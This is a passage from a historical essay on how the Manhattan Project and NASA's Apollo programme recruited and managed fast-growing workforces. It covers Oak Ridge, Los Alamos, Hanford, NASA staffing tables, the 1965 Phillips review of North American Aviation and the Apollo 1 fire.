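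The managers of three Oak Ridge installations praised the technical soldiers in 1945, and the works manager at Tennessee Eastman called their work "of consistently high caliber", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Letters of thanks at the end of a war are weak evidence. *Scientists in uniform* (Seidel, 1993) gives stronger evidence, reporting that George Kistiakowsky, who ran explosives work at Los Alamos, threatened to resign unless the Army treated his SED men better. He probably would not have done that if he could easily have replaced them.

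### When workers needed to know why

The calutron operators are said to have won because they didn't ask questions, and the soldiers in the computing group are said to have improved because their questions were answered. These explanations can both be true if the jobs were different. An operator could gain little by improvising on a machine that others had already tuned, whereas the calculation still had many inefficiencies that an inventive person could remove.

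Not all calculation required understanding, however. Another group at Los Alamos, at first mostly scientists' wives, used mechanical desk calculators. Nobody gave them a talk like Feynman's, but their work was useful throughout the war. Mary Frankel, a mathematician and Stanley's wife, broke each problem into simple operations and wrote out the instructions. The group ran its more important calculations twice to catch mistakes. In March 1944, before the IBM machines arrived, the group tested the implosion calculation, with each member doing one operation and passing the result on by card. According to Lewis, they were as fast as the laboratory expected the machines to be, though in a later race against the real machines they tired after two days.

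Keeping workers ignorant could also be dangerous. Feynman recalls that Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, visited Oak Ridge because its staff kept measuring their uranium wrong. Segrè saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way. The Army knew how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and was sure the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235, so a much smaller amount in solution could start a chain reaction that would kill the people nearby.

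Feynman inspected the Oak Ridge plant and found a worse problem, boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of the same wall. The Army wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. He argued that they could not follow rules they did not understand, and a colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. The plant's engineers then set up groups to make their own calculations and changed its design.

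This account also comes from a memoir, and it portrays Feynman favorably. The danger is hard to blame on hasty hiring, though, because the Army would have withheld the same information from a chemist with twenty years' experience. The people who designed the calutron operators' job had foreseen most of what could go wrong, but nobody had done the same for the storage of enriched uranium.

### DuPont's spare channels

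The first large reactor at Hanford started in September 1944, less than two years after the first chain reaction in Chicago. After some hours it lost power and shut down because of xenon-135, a gas that forms as uranium splits and that absorbs neutrons very strongly. Once the reactor stopped, the xenon decayed and the chain reaction could resume, as the Atomic Archive's *Xenon Poisoning* explains. More uranium would supply enough neutrons to overcome the xenon, but the reactor needed room for it.

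DuPont had built the reactor with 2,004 fuel channels, up from about 1,500 in the earlier design. Crawford Greenewalt, who led DuPont's technical work on the reactor, says in the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* that the extra capacity was "the thing that saved us". Some scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious.

Participants later disagreed about who had insisted on the extra channels, and why. George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant, said in an interview kept by the Nuclear Museum that he and Greenewalt had wanted a safety factor "against misadventure". Dale Babcock, a DuPont chemist, recalled in another Nuclear Museum account that the company had come to think the reactor would probably not reach its planned power of 250 megawatts, and that it made the change just before the shielding blocks left for Hanford. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start Up* instead credits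 a DuPont engineer named Worthington, who added a third more channels because chemical engineers normally allowed that margin.

According to the Physics Today account, the reactor reached a steady output with around 1,950 channels in use, so it needed nearly all of the extra ones. Graves's interviewer referred to a margin of ten per cent, which would have given about 1,650, too few. DuPont had not added the extra third in anticipation of xenon, so there was some luck in this. DuPont's group also included the physicist John Wheeler, so the story does not divide neatly into wise engineers and careless physicists.

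The spare channels and the reactor's recovery are well documented, though the reasons for building the channels come from people's recollections. But this is evidence about engineers DuPont transferred from its other business, not about new recruits. Those engineers had experience with plants that did not work as designed, and Hanford benefited from that experience without having to train anyone.

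Physicists did less well at industrial management. At Los Alamos, the builders finished the theatre before the laboratories because nobody had told them how many gas and water pipes a laboratory needed. Feynman says that his colleague Robert Wilson decided the numbers on the spot. The laboratory's early leaders expected to need about 300 people, but by the end of the war some 7,000 lived and worked there. The Atomic Archive's *Taking Care of Business* attributes supply problems partly to the academics' inexperience with logistics, as well as to secrecy and wartime shortages. In late 1944 an industrial engineer, Hartley Rowe, came to help the laboratory move from research to production.

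### Dismissals, spies and accidents

A high dismissal rate could mean that a project hired the wrong people. If nearly everyone who left either resigned or was dismissed, the turnover figures imply that Tennessee Eastman dismissed about 3 per cent of its workers a month in early 1945. The construction sites dismissed 5 or 6 per cent a month in early 1944. These high rates are consistent with recruiters hiring people on the spot and leaving supervisors to find out later who could do the job well.

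But absenteeism was the main reason for dismissal, so these rates do not measure incompetence. Some dismissals had nothing to do with performance. Former calutron operators told of colleagues who disappeared from their jobs, and the National Park Service reports that this was often because they had asked too many questions. The Manhattan District wanted contractors to pay enough to avoid "a poor quality of worker", but without a count of dismissals for bad work, we can't tell how far it succeeded.

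The project's worst security failures are better documented. David Greenglass, an SED machinist who reached Los Alamos in August 1944, made parts for the explosives work and gave the Soviet Union sketches of the moulds for the implosion bomb's explosives. Theodore Hall, a Harvard physics student, was 18 when the laboratory recruited him. He approached Soviet agents during a visit to New York late in 1944 and told them about implosion. The project was wrong to trust either man with secrets, but as far as is known both did their official jobs competently, and Hall was a gifted physicist.

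Fast hiring partly explains Greenglass's case. He and his wife had belonged to a communist youth organisation, which a slower and more careful check might have found. Fast hiring explains Hall's case less well, because he was too young to have much of a past and seems to have decided to pass on secrets only after he arrived. It hardly applies to Klaus Fuchs, whose information was probably worth more to the Soviet Union than that of either American. Fuchs was an established physicist who had worked on the British bomb project since 1941, and the Americans relied on Britain's clearance. The Army did look into political background. According to Feynman, its agents woke Kemeny in the night and questioned him under bright lights because they suspected his father of being a communist.

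The two fatal criticality accidents at Los Alamos both happened after the fighting had ended and involved the same ball of plutonium. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a young physicist, was working alone at night, against the rules, stacking heavy bricks around the plutonium to reflect neutrons back into it. He dropped a brick on top, which started a chain reaction, and he died of radiation poisoning 25 days later. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the plutonium, using a screwdriver to keep the shell from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later.

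Slotin was one of the most experienced people in the world at this work and had helped to assemble the core for the first bomb test, so his death can't be blamed on hiring novices. In both cases, one slip of the hand was enough to kill because the laboratory let people do the experiment without a mechanical safeguard. Wartime hurry may have encouraged that practice, but more careful hiring would not have corrected it.

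### Why divided work was safer, and its limits

In the cases that went well, a few experts handled the uncertain part of a problem and gave other people the rest in pieces, with clear instructions. This protects quality because a person can learn one operation sooner than a whole subject, and a supervisor can check a small result by repeating it or by watching a dial. The burden falls on the experts, who have to know enough about the whole problem to decide where to divide it.

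The recruits did not always know enough. In late 1943 the desk-calculator group at Los Alamos could not calculate accurately and quickly enough how neutrons would spread through the awkward shapes inside a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. The group had grown from about a dozen people to about twenty over the summer and had new forms and faster machines. Lewis explains that it took the theorists until the summer of 1944 to put the problem into a form the group could process efficiently. A lack of housing also kept the laboratory from hiring many more people, so this episode isn't a clear test of whether more staff would have solved the problem, but better mathematics would probably have helped more during those months.

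Such episodes are easy to miss because popular histories tend to cover the sites and groups that succeeded. A computing laboratory that IBM set up at Columbia University in May 1945 to help Los Alamos is much less famous than Feynman's group. Wallace Eckert, a pioneer of scientific calculation with punched cards, directed it. Feynman went there to show the staff how to wire the machines, and the laboratory managed two time steps a day on a problem about the bomb's radiation. The staff were good and the task was well divided, but Archer reports that the laboratory eventually gave up the effort because theorists could solve the equations faster by analysis.

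## 1958–1967: How NASA and its contractors staffed Apollo

NASA had none of the Manhattan Project's powers over labour. It could not take machinists from firms that wanted to keep them or pick science graduates out of Army camps. But it could recruit openly, it had more than eight years between Kennedy's speech in May 1961 and the end of the decade, and the United States already had a large aircraft and missile industry.

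NASA's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, or 24 per cent a year. The number of contractors' employees doing its work grew much faster, from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, or 59 per cent a year. Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt (1976), in *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*, also give the number of scientists and engineers in each group:

| June | NASA staff | NASA scientists and engineers | Contractors' employees | Contractors' scientists and engineers |
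|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1960 | 10,200 | 3,500 | 36,500 | 7,300 |
| 1961 | 17,500 | 5,800 | 57,500 | 12,600 |
| 1962 | 23,700 | 8,200 | 115,500 | 25,000 |
| 1963 | 29,900 | 11,000 | 218,400 | 48,200 |
| 1964 | 32,500 | 12,400 | 347,100 | 68,800 |
| 1965 | 34,300 | 13,500 | 376,700 | 72,600 |
| 1966 | 36,000 | 14,300 | 360,000 | 77,400 |
| 1967 | 36,200 | 14,500 | 272,900 | 64,800 |
| 1968 | 35,000 | 13,715 | 211,200 | 51,350 |

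### Firms that already employed engineers

Contractors accounted for 93 per cent of the growth between 1960 and 1965. The contractor figure counts people working on NASA contracts, whether or not their employers had just hired them. If an aircraft company moved an engineer from a missile to a Moon rocket, the count went up by one, although the company had no more engineers than before. So 59 per cent a year is how fast NASA could place work with existing firms, which was much faster than the country could have trained new engineers.

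NASA had chosen to rely on contractors before Apollo began. T. Keith Glennan, its first administrator, used private firms and universities partly because the Eisenhower administration distrusted large government establishments. According to American Spacecraft, Kennedy and the next administrator, James Webb, did not share that distrust, but thought contracting was politically useful and the best way to meet the deadline. It was also almost the only way to use the people and equipment that aerospace firms and universities already had.

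NASA awarded the contract for the Apollo spacecraft quickly. It asked for proposals in September 1961 and signed with the firm later called Rockwell International in December, less than seven months after Kennedy's speech. The main contractors for the Saturn rockets then hired more than 250 subcontractors. American Spacecraft reports that NASA's procurement actions rose from roughly 44,000 in 1960 to almost 300,000 in 1965. Each new contract could add a whole team to the programme without NASA interviewing any of its members.

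Much of the aerospace industry had grown by building missiles. The National Research Council's *Toward Better Utilization of Scientific and Engineering Talent* (1964) describes how government decisions over the previous fifteen years had determined where hundreds of thousands of scientists and engineers worked. It attributes the large share of them in defence and space mainly to missiles and other advanced weapons and, more recently, to the lunar programme. More than half of the scientists and engineers doing research and development in private industry were working on projects that the federal government paid for and supervised. Firms could therefore staff Apollo with people who already knew how to build complicated machines to a government specification. NASA's totals do not separate these people from new recruits, so it is uncertain how many moved from missile work.

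### How many worked on Apollo

The familiar figure of 400,000 workers is too high for Apollo alone. American Spacecraft describes all 376,700 contractor employees as working on the lunar programme, but that count covers everything NASA did, including aeronautics and weather satellites. Van Nimmen and colleagues put human spaceflight at 69.3 per cent of the combined NASA and contractor workforce of 411,000 in June 1965, or about 285,000 people. Some of them worked on Gemini, the programme of two-man flights that prepared for Apollo.

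The same calculation for scientists and engineers gives about 63,000 in human spaceflight in June 1966, when their total across all NASA programmes peaked at 91,700. A year later, after the Gemini flights had ended, it gives about 51,000, nearly all of whom must have been working on Apollo or on plans to reuse its equipment. Apollo's own peak was therefore probably between 51,000 and 63,000 scientists and engineers. Including the tracking stations and scientific probes that also served the Moon landings would raise this somewhat. Webb encouraged people to count them as part of Apollo because it helped him justify the probes' budgets.

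NASA's own staff made up a small part of this group. In its budget for 1965, NASA assigned 9,369 of its 33,200 permanent posts directly to Apollo. Another 10,900 were support posts shared among all programmes.

Scientists and engineers made up 21 to 26 per cent of the combined workforce in every year from 1960 to 1968. The published totals combine the two groups, but most must have been engineers. In 1966 industry employed 82 per cent of the scientists and engineers, while universities and non-profit bodies employed under 3 per cent, not counting two large university-run laboratories. Apollo's technical staff came mainly from companies, whereas the Manhattan Project had drawn its leading scientists from universities.

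Apollo also relied less on builders. Construction of facilities accounted for 17.5 per cent of NASA's combined workforce in 1964, compared with two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's in June 1944. The remaining jobs still varied widely. About a fifth of the 1965 total, for example, is listed under materials and supplies, which presumably means people who made things that NASA's contractors bought.

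These contractor figures are all approximate. The law required NASA to count its own employees accurately, but at first nobody had a system for counting contractors' employees. The 59 per cent growth rate depends on the 1960 figure, which is probably among the weakest in the series. But even if the true number in 1960 was 50,000, contractor employment still grew by about half each year.

Employment peaked in 1965, four years before the landing. By 1968 the number of contractor employees had fallen by 44 per cent, because Apollo was moving from development and manufacture into flights. The Manhattan Project also employed the most people while it was still building its equipment.

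### The teams NASA inherited

NASA began work on 1 October 1958 with about 8,000 people because it took over an existing agency, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which had been studying flight since the First World War. Only about 2,650 of these people were scientists and engineers, while about 3,560 worked in trades and labouring jobs. NACA's staff had done nearly all their research in their own laboratories and knew little about managing large projects carried out by other organisations, but by 1962 NASA was spending 90 per cent of its money outside the agency.

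Two military groups brought experience that NACA lacked. In November 1958, 148 people came from the Navy's Vanguard satellite project. The Army's rocket team at Huntsville, Alabama, was much larger and was already developing the Saturn rocket. Wernher von Braun, who had built the V-2 missile for Germany during World War II, led the team. NASA asked for about half of the team's division late in 1958, but the Army took a year to agree to give up the division.

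NASA's paid staff rose by 5,810 in the second half of 1960, the fastest growth in the agency's early history. Nearly three-quarters of that growth came in July, when 4,256 people moved from the Army's payroll to NASA's. Most of them stayed where they were and went on with the same work. Ordinary hiring, minus departures, added only 1,561 people.

Kraemer's *Organizing for Exploration* estimates that a little over 80 per cent of NASA's engineers and scientists in the 1960s and 1970s carried the experience of NACA, the Army missile agency and the Navy groups in their "corporate memory". The estimate makes more sense if it includes newcomers who learned the work at centres that these groups had started, because 80 per cent can hardly have worked for the groups themselves. NASA had only 5,800 scientists and engineers in June 1961, after all the transfers, and 14,300 five years later. Even if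 nobody had left, the earlier staff would have been about 40 per cent of the later total.

Several of NASA's new centres began as part of an older one. The Huntsville centre transferred 338 people to the launch centre at Cape Canaveral in July 1962 and another 276 in May 1963. By mid-1966 the launch centre employed 2,669 people. New recruits therefore joined colleagues who had worked together for years and already knew how to prepare a rocket for launch.

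NASA was also good at keeping people. In 1963, one of its busiest years for hiring, about 3,700 permanent employees left, or a little over 1 per cent of the permanent staff each month. Tennessee Eastman had lost 6.6 per cent a month at Oak Ridge. The difference is not surprising, since NASA's jobs were mostly more skilled and better protected, and its employees did not have to live in a fenced town. With turnover this low, most of NASA's new hires added to its staff instead of replacing people who had left.

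### From 35 engineers to 1,514

The appendix *Personnel Growth* follows one organisation from 35 scientists and engineers in October 1958 to 1,514 in June 1963. These are some of its figures, with the share of scientists and engineers worked out from them:

| Date | Total staff | Scientists and engineers | Share of staff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| October 1958 | 45 | 35 | 78% |
| December 1959 | 508 | 266 | 52% |
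| December 1960 | 668 | 329 | 49% |
| June 1961 | 794 | 354 | 45% |
| December 1961 | 1,152 | 470 | 41% |
| June 1962 | 1,786 | 799 | 45% |
| December 1962 | 2,392 | 1,254 | 52% |
| June 1963 | 3,345 | 1,514 | 45% |

The unnamed organisation in the table is almost certainly the Space Task Group, which NASA formed at its Langley laboratory in Virginia to put an American into space. The group became the Manned Spacecraft Center in 1961 and moved to Houston in 1962. Van Nimmen and colleagues give the centre's total staff from June 1961 onwards. Four of their five figures up to June 1963 match the table exactly, and the fifth differs by six people. They also put the Space Task Group at 490 in November 1959 and about 660 in January 1961, close to the figures above.

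The number of scientists and engineers more than doubled each year on average over the whole period, but growth was uneven. The group formed quickly around people from Langley, then added only 88 scientists and engineers in the eighteen months to June 1961. After Kennedy's speech, it grew from 354 to 1,514 in two years, doubling roughly every eleven months.

That is more than three newcomers for each person already there, doing work that hardly anyone in the country had done before. The centre managed this partly because its existing staff had just spent two and a half years on Mercury, the first American programme to put people into space. They had designed a capsule, dealt with the company that built it, and learned from launches that failed. As Mercury wound down, the number of NASA staff working on it fell from 850 in January 1962 to 400 in July 1963. NASA's *Human Dimensions* describes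 most of the Mercury staff as moving straight to Apollo.

Many of the newcomers were experienced too. Joseph Loftus, a senior official at the centre, recalled that the more senior recruits tended to go to the offices that managed the programmes, while younger ones went to flight operations or engineering, where experienced staff could train them in the centre's methods. The centre hired administrators who had done similar jobs elsewhere. Its head of contracts had handled the Air Force's B-70 bomber, and its head of personnel had recruited researchers for the Army missile agency.

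The engineers who joined the group had also chosen the kind of work they preferred. Hewitt Phillips, an aeronautical researcher at Langley, had studied how spacecraft might meet in orbit, but he stayed at Langley to continue his research. Christopher Kraft, who had worked under Phillips for many years and credited him with most of what he knew about engineering, left to run flight operations. A good researcher could thus contribute to Apollo by training someone better suited to it.

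The staff table also shows how much support a growing group needs. Scientists and engineers were 78 per cent of the original 45 people, but about 45 per cent of the staff in June 1963. Wesley Hjornevik, who ran administration, said that when he arrived in March 1961, only 30 or 40 of the 700 people were in support jobs, because Langley's staff did that work. When the group moved to Texas, it had to build an administrative staff from scratch.

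The move to Houston made fast growth harder to absorb. In the spring of 1962, 751 people moved there, and by July the centre had hired another 689 there. They worked in a dozen buildings around the city while contractors built the new site. Dennis Fielder, who arrived then, compared the place to particles jostling in a fluid and said it was not easy to find out what you were supposed to do. Almost everyone worked six or seven days a week. The Apollo office sent a memo asking for fewer meetings, and Hjornevik sent another insisting that people take at least two weeks' holiday.

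Running three programmes at once also strained the available staff. Most Mercury people went to Apollo, so the Gemini office relied more on its own manager and on McDonnell, which had built the Mercury capsule. The centre had enough people to run each programme, but too few who could carry experience from one to the next. *Human Dimensions* concludes that Gemini's separation kept the centre from passing all of Gemini's lessons on to Apollo.

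### Supervising the contractors

NASA's engineers had to check contractors' work. In 1960 contractors had about two scientists and engineers for each one at NASA, and by 1965 they had more than five. If NASA had only signed contracts, it would have had trouble telling whether the companies were doing the job properly.

To prevent this, NASA decided in 1960 that its centres should be able to think up a spaceflight project, write its technical specifications and supervise the contractor. In Houston, engineers kept workshops where they built prototypes of capsules, heat exchangers and computer equipment. Kraft said this practical experience made them better at managing contractors, because they understood the hardware and had often helped to design it. This is the centre's flattering view of its own methods, but it explains why NASA needed its own experienced engineers even though contractors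 did most of the work.

Under this arrangement, NASA did not have to supervise every newcomer itself. A company's managers could assign and correct their own engineers' work, while a smaller group at NASA set requirements and looked for problems where the parts met. As at Los Alamos, experts divided a large job into pieces that others could do. Apollo had far more people who could supervise a piece, because companies had spent years building aircraft and missiles.

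### Smaller sources of experienced people

The Space Task Group got some of its best engineers from Avro Canada. In 1959 the Canadian government cancelled the Arrow, an advanced fighter the company was developing, and some of the company's engineers went to work for NASA. Accounts usually put their number at about thirty, which would be under 1 per cent of NASA's scientists and engineers in 1960 but more than a tenth of the Space Task Group's in mid-1959. James Chamberlin, the best known of them, became chief of the group's engineering division and then the first manager of Gemini, a programme he had urged NASA to take on. His experience at Avro influenced how closely he worked with contractors.

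NASA also had few military officers on loan. Van Nimmen and colleagues count 77 at the end of 1960 and 323 at the end of 1966, when they were just under 1 per cent of NASA's staff. More than nine in ten had scientific or engineering duties. They were more important than their number suggests, since one of them, Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had managed the Minuteman missile, directed the whole Apollo programme from 1964. The Manhattan District, by contrast, recruited thousands of technical soldiers.

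NASA also hired directly from the industry its contractors depended on. *NASA Engineers and the Age of Apollo* describes the life of George Sieger, who had flown fighters for the Air Force and was testing aircraft for McDonnell. In 1960 he answered a Space Task Group advertisement in *Aviation Week* for capable young men with experience operating equipment. He was soon working in the control centre at Cape Canaveral during Mercury launches.

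### New graduates and people NASA passed over

Some younger engineers had trained with NACA for years before Apollo existed. Ed Beckwith was nailing heels onto shoes in a Virginia factory when he joined Langley as an apprentice in June 1953. He started in the sheet metal shop, then alternated between laboratory jobs and college terms until he earned a degree in aeronautical engineering in 1958. Matthew O'Day trained under a similar scheme at NACA's Lewis laboratory in Ohio, then went to the California Institute of Technology for two more degrees with NASA's help. These schemes gave the agency a small number of engineers whose work it already knew, but Beckwith's training took five years.

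A new graduate could be useful while he continued to study. William McIver joined Lewis in 1957 with a degree in mechanical engineering, hoping to work with its leading theorists. Lewis politely told him he was not ready and assigned him to other research. He completed a master's degree in 1959 and a doctorate in 1964, making up the hours at weekends, and eventually worked with one of the theorists he had admired.

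NASA did not always use its recruits well. Richard Ashton, a physics student in Virginia, came to Langley in 1964 hoping to do research. He found students photocopying and running errands, and permanent staff drinking coffee and reading newspapers. After three months he moved to a research division, which he enjoyed. NASA then paid for him to do a master's degree, but when he returned, managers kept giving him support jobs. He was one of the few black engineers there, and he said black engineers did not usually work in research.

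Marylyn Goode had a master's degree in physics and had programmed computers before she came to Langley in 1967. Her managers put her in a pool of women who did calculations, although she saw men with mathematics degrees go straight to work alongside the engineers. It took her five years to get out of the pool. A few interviews cannot show how much talent NASA wasted this way, but its engineers in the Apollo years were almost all white men, so it was probably choosing from fewer people than it could have.

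### What the draft contributed

The draft influenced people's education and choice of jobs, though it did not assign them to Apollo. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said in 1966 that "the draft is the largest educational institution in the world." Military service helped several of the engineers in *NASA Engineers and the Age of Apollo*, whether they were drafted or volunteered. Sieger learned to fly and work with ground crews in the Air Force. Hank Smith trained as a Navy pilot during the Korean War and then studied civil engineering on the GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education. He joined NASA in 1964 and helped design the launch site in Florida. Service could also delay a career, and Smith was about 28 when he finished his degree.

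The draft gave men who had not served a reason to study and then take a technical job, because students could usually get deferments and some graduates got them for their jobs. Ed Collins finished a degree in nuclear engineering in 1962 and was about to lose his deferment. He turned down a well-paid job with a heating and air-conditioning company and took a civilian job redesigning pipes on Navy ships. Later that year he moved to Langley, where he says NASA "still had a lot of slots".

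Collins is only one case, and he might have ended up at NASA anyway. But it is reasonable to think deferments made government and defence work more attractive than pay alone would have. Unlike the wartime boards that threatened to draft men who left the bomb project, this system let young engineers choose among employers, so NASA had to compete for them.

### The complaint that Apollo took people from other work

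From 1961, the year of the lunar decision, Kennedy's government worried that Apollo would take engineers away from other work. Kennedy asked the National Academy of Sciences that year to study how well the country used its technical people, according to the White House when it published Johnson's *Letter to Dr. Killian in Response to Report* (1964). The Academy appointed a committee under James Killian, the chairman of MIT's governing body. Killian had some reason to share the worry, because universities were competing with NASA for staff, but MIT was also designing Apollo's guidance system.

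The committee reported in June 1964 that, as far as it could learn, nobody had adequately studied how the lunar programme would affect the supply of scientists and engineers before the government committed itself. The National Research Council report adds that a useful study was probably impossible, partly because the information did not exist. The committee wanted the government to estimate how many technical people any large programme, such as the proposed supersonic airliner, would need, and what other work would lose, before deciding to go ahead.

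The committee also warned against letting "big science" crowd out individual researchers, university teaching and civilian industry. It had little basis for judging how much these had already suffered, since it found that past decisions had rested on hunches and fragmentary information. It noted that NASA had collected figures on its contractors' scientists and engineers, as the law required, while the Department of Defense had very little such information.

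The committee thought it critical to know how easily scientists and engineers could switch from one kind of work to another, a question that matters especially for fast growth, but it found little useful information. Apollo had by then moved tens of thousands of them onto its contracts, yet nobody could say with much confidence which people adapted well or how long it took.

The committee did not think producing more scientists and engineers would be enough to solve the problem. According to the National Research Council report, increasing their number at the expense of quality "may be more harmful than helpful", and overloading the existing ones could also lower standards. The committee put more weight on better managers. It argued that one bad decision about the design of a space vehicle could delay the work by a year and use up a thousand person-years of technical effort. It also complained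 that companies were "stockpiling" engineers, which suggests some people on the contractors' payrolls had less to do than one would assume from the headcounts.

Any estimate of how much other work suffered depends partly on which people one counts. The United States had well over a million scientists and engineers in the mid-1960s, so the 91,700 on NASA's programmes in 1966 were less than a tenth of the total, though a larger share of those doing research and development. The number on NASA's programmes had also risen quickly, by 26,000 in the year to June 1963 and by another 22,000 in the following year. Employers trying to hire rocket engineers or control systems specialists in those years may have had good reason to complain, even if most engineers in the country had nothing to do with space.

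Johnson thanked Killian in July 1964 and called the committee's advice timely. He supported its call for higher government salaries, and asked his science adviser and the Secretary of Labor to report on what else the government should do. By then NASA's contractors had already reached 92 per cent of their peak employment, so anything the government learned about planning such programmes would mostly help later ones.

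## How Apollo's faults arose and were caught

In 1964 the Killian committee complained that companies were stockpiling engineers. Eighteen months later NASA decided that North American Aviation (later Rockwell International), one of its most important contractors, had too many people. The company was building Apollo's command module, in which the crew lived; the service module, which held the main engine and supplies; and the S-II, the second stage of the Saturn V rocket. All three were late and over budget. In November 1965 Samuel Phillips, Apollo's director, took a team to California to find out why.

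### The Phillips review

The team spent two weeks examining the division that did the work. The *Phillips Report* (1965) concluded that the division was overstaffed and that both programmes "can be done, and done better, with fewer people". Engineering, manufacturing and quality control were spread over so many departments and layers that it was hard to hold anyone responsible for a result. Each programme manager directly controlled less than half of the labour on his programme. Departments set their own schedules and budgets, and changed their plans when they failed to meet them.

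Workmanship was poor too. Inspectors rejected a lot of the hardware, and NASA's inspectors kept finding defects that company inspectors had missed. The factory also shipped equipment before finishing it. George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, complained in a letter sent with the review that an S-II test stage had arrived with about 21,000 hours of work still to do. By December the figure was over 50,000.

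Drawings arrived late, incomplete or wrong, so people on the shop floor could not plan their work and were not to blame for some of this. By April 1965 North American had finished only 526 of nearly 4,000 drawings for the version of the command module that would go to the Moon, according to American Spacecraft's *Searching for Order*. Alan Kehlet, who managed that version, told NASA in November that part of the delay came from systems nobody had defined in time, and that NASA shared the blame for this.

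Staff of a House subcommittee had spent three months in 1965 looking for bottlenecks. They listed the late drawings among them, but the subcommittee concluded that Apollo was on schedule, as Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* reports. Phillips had picked people who already knew the company and its two programmes well, which probably helped them see more than the subcommittee did.

Phillips left the remedies to North American, but he wanted an answer by the end of January 1966 and planned to bring the same team back in March. He also recommended that NASA put off an incentive contract for the S-II until the programme was under control. Mueller urged the company's president to move out people who were not contributing, especially senior ones. Time reports that NASA at some point forced the company to cut 3,000 employees and sent extra inspectors to its plants, though it is unclear whether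 the review led to this.

NASA officials later testified that the company had responded well. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences praised the review in *NASA-Spacecraft Contractor Relations* (1968), but said nobody had made clear why NASA's own centres had let matters get so bad beforehand.

Grumman, which built the lunar module, was late with the ground equipment for checking the spacecraft, so it put the engineers and manufacturing workers on a 56-hour week and hired more staff. Apollo Explorer reports no measurable improvement. Design was about 80 per cent complete, and the bottleneck was in making the equipment. Phillips and Mueller suggested buying components from General Electric and other firms that were already having more success with them.

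### The fire

On 27 January 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch inside command module 012 at Cape Kennedy when a fire broke out. It used up the cabin's oxygen in about 25 seconds, and the three men died from breathing toxic gases. Rescuers needed almost five minutes to get the hatch off.

The review board NASA appointed never established what started the fire. NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* gives an electrical arc near the cabin floor as the most probable cause. Three design choices made an arc so dangerous.

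The first was the pure oxygen in the cabin, which NASA had told North American to use in August 1962. In space the cabin would hold oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch, about a third of normal air pressure. A system with one gas was simpler and lighter than one with two, and it avoided the risk of decompression sickness if the cabin suddenly lost pressure. But during the rehearsal the oxygen was at 16.7 pounds per square inch, a little above normal air pressure, and many materials burn fiercely in pure oxygen at that pressure.

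The cabin also contained a lot of flammable material, and NASA had relied mainly on preventing sparks. North American later admitted that people had concentrated on testing materials individually, and that neither it nor NASA had fully understood how the materials would burn together as arranged in the spacecraft.

The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. Even without a fire, removing it took at least 90 seconds. NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch like those on its earlier spacecraft. According to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), NASA decided that the danger of one opening by accident in space outweighed the benefit.

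The people who made these decisions knew the subject and chose deliberately, but they had thought mostly about fires in space. Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft in Houston, reviewed the choice of atmosphere with his specialists in March 1965 and concluded that pure oxygen was safer. In September 1966 Hilliard Paige of General Electric warned him about fires on the ground. Yet, as Apollo Explorer's *Moonport* explains, the launch centre did not take its usual precautions for a dangerous test because nobody had classed the rehearsal as hazardous, and no fire or medical team was standing by.

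The board also listed failures of workmanship and inspection. It found faults in the design, manufacture and installation of the wiring, and soldered joints that leaked a flammable coolant. North American delivered the spacecraft before carrying out 113 significant engineering orders, and engineers issued another 623 orders after delivery. Investigators taking the spacecraft apart found a wrench socket left inside.

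North American disputed some of this, objecting to the word "chronic" for the faults in the cooling and air system and saying its wiring was meant to be functional rather than beautiful. But one of its own inspectors at the Cape, Thomas Baron, had been complaining about poor workmanship and broken safety rules. The company dismissed him three weeks before the fire, after he leaked his notes to reporters. Much of what he wrote was hearsay, and a colleague he named as a source contradicted him before Congress. Even so, Apollo Explorer reports that some company officials later conceded about half of his charges.

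Bad wiring may have started the fire and leaking coolant may have fed it, although the board could not prove either. Better workmanship would have made a fire less likely but would not have given the crew much more chance of escaping once it started.

### How far rapid hiring was to blame

Rapid hiring explains very little about the choice of oxygen, materials or hatch. Experienced engineers made those decisions, and the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences noted that "hundreds of highly-trained people", including the astronauts, had failed to see the danger. The committee thought years of safe testing and flying with pure oxygen had made them complacent, in which case experience may even have made things worse.

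Hiring may have contributed more to the poor workmanship. Phillips wanted more knowledgeable supervisors on the overtime shifts, which suggests that some workers were not getting enough guidance. But he did not compare the mistakes of new and experienced workers, and the board did not mention recruitment in any of its eleven findings.

Similar faults had occurred in Mercury, which began well before most of Apollo's hiring. Time's *An Epilogue to Ineptitude* cites NASA's report on Mercury, which describes contractors spending time and money to replace unsuitable materials because someone had not followed the approved list. Mercury had also grown quickly, so rapid hiring may still have contributed, but these faults show that a much smaller programme could have the same trouble.

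Fast growth probably did its harm mainly by making companies harder to manage. A company can add departments faster than it can decide who is responsible for what, and that was Phillips's main complaint. NASA officials testified that his findings had nothing to do with the fire. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and their claim seems too strong, because Phillips and the board both described defective work that inspectors missed and hardware that left the factory unfinished.

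### The controls

NASA took many of its controls from missile programmes. Engineers in the 1950s had learned that a rocket's vibration could break a joint or loosen a wire almost anywhere in the vehicle. According to Stephen Johnson's *The Secret of Apollo*, they responded by testing electronic parts on shaking tables, training and certifying the people who soldered them, and tracing every part from the factory to the flight. Inspectors watched and recorded the work, and they reported through a separate chain of command so that managers could not pressure them.

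A young technician had to know how to make a particular joint, and somebody else checked it. Like the calutron operators at Oak Ridge, he did not need to understand the whole machine.

In August 1965 Mueller and Phillips added six formal checkpoints:

1. A preliminary review of the basic design.
2. A critical review of the specifications and drawings before manufacture.
3. A comparison of the finished hardware with its drawings.
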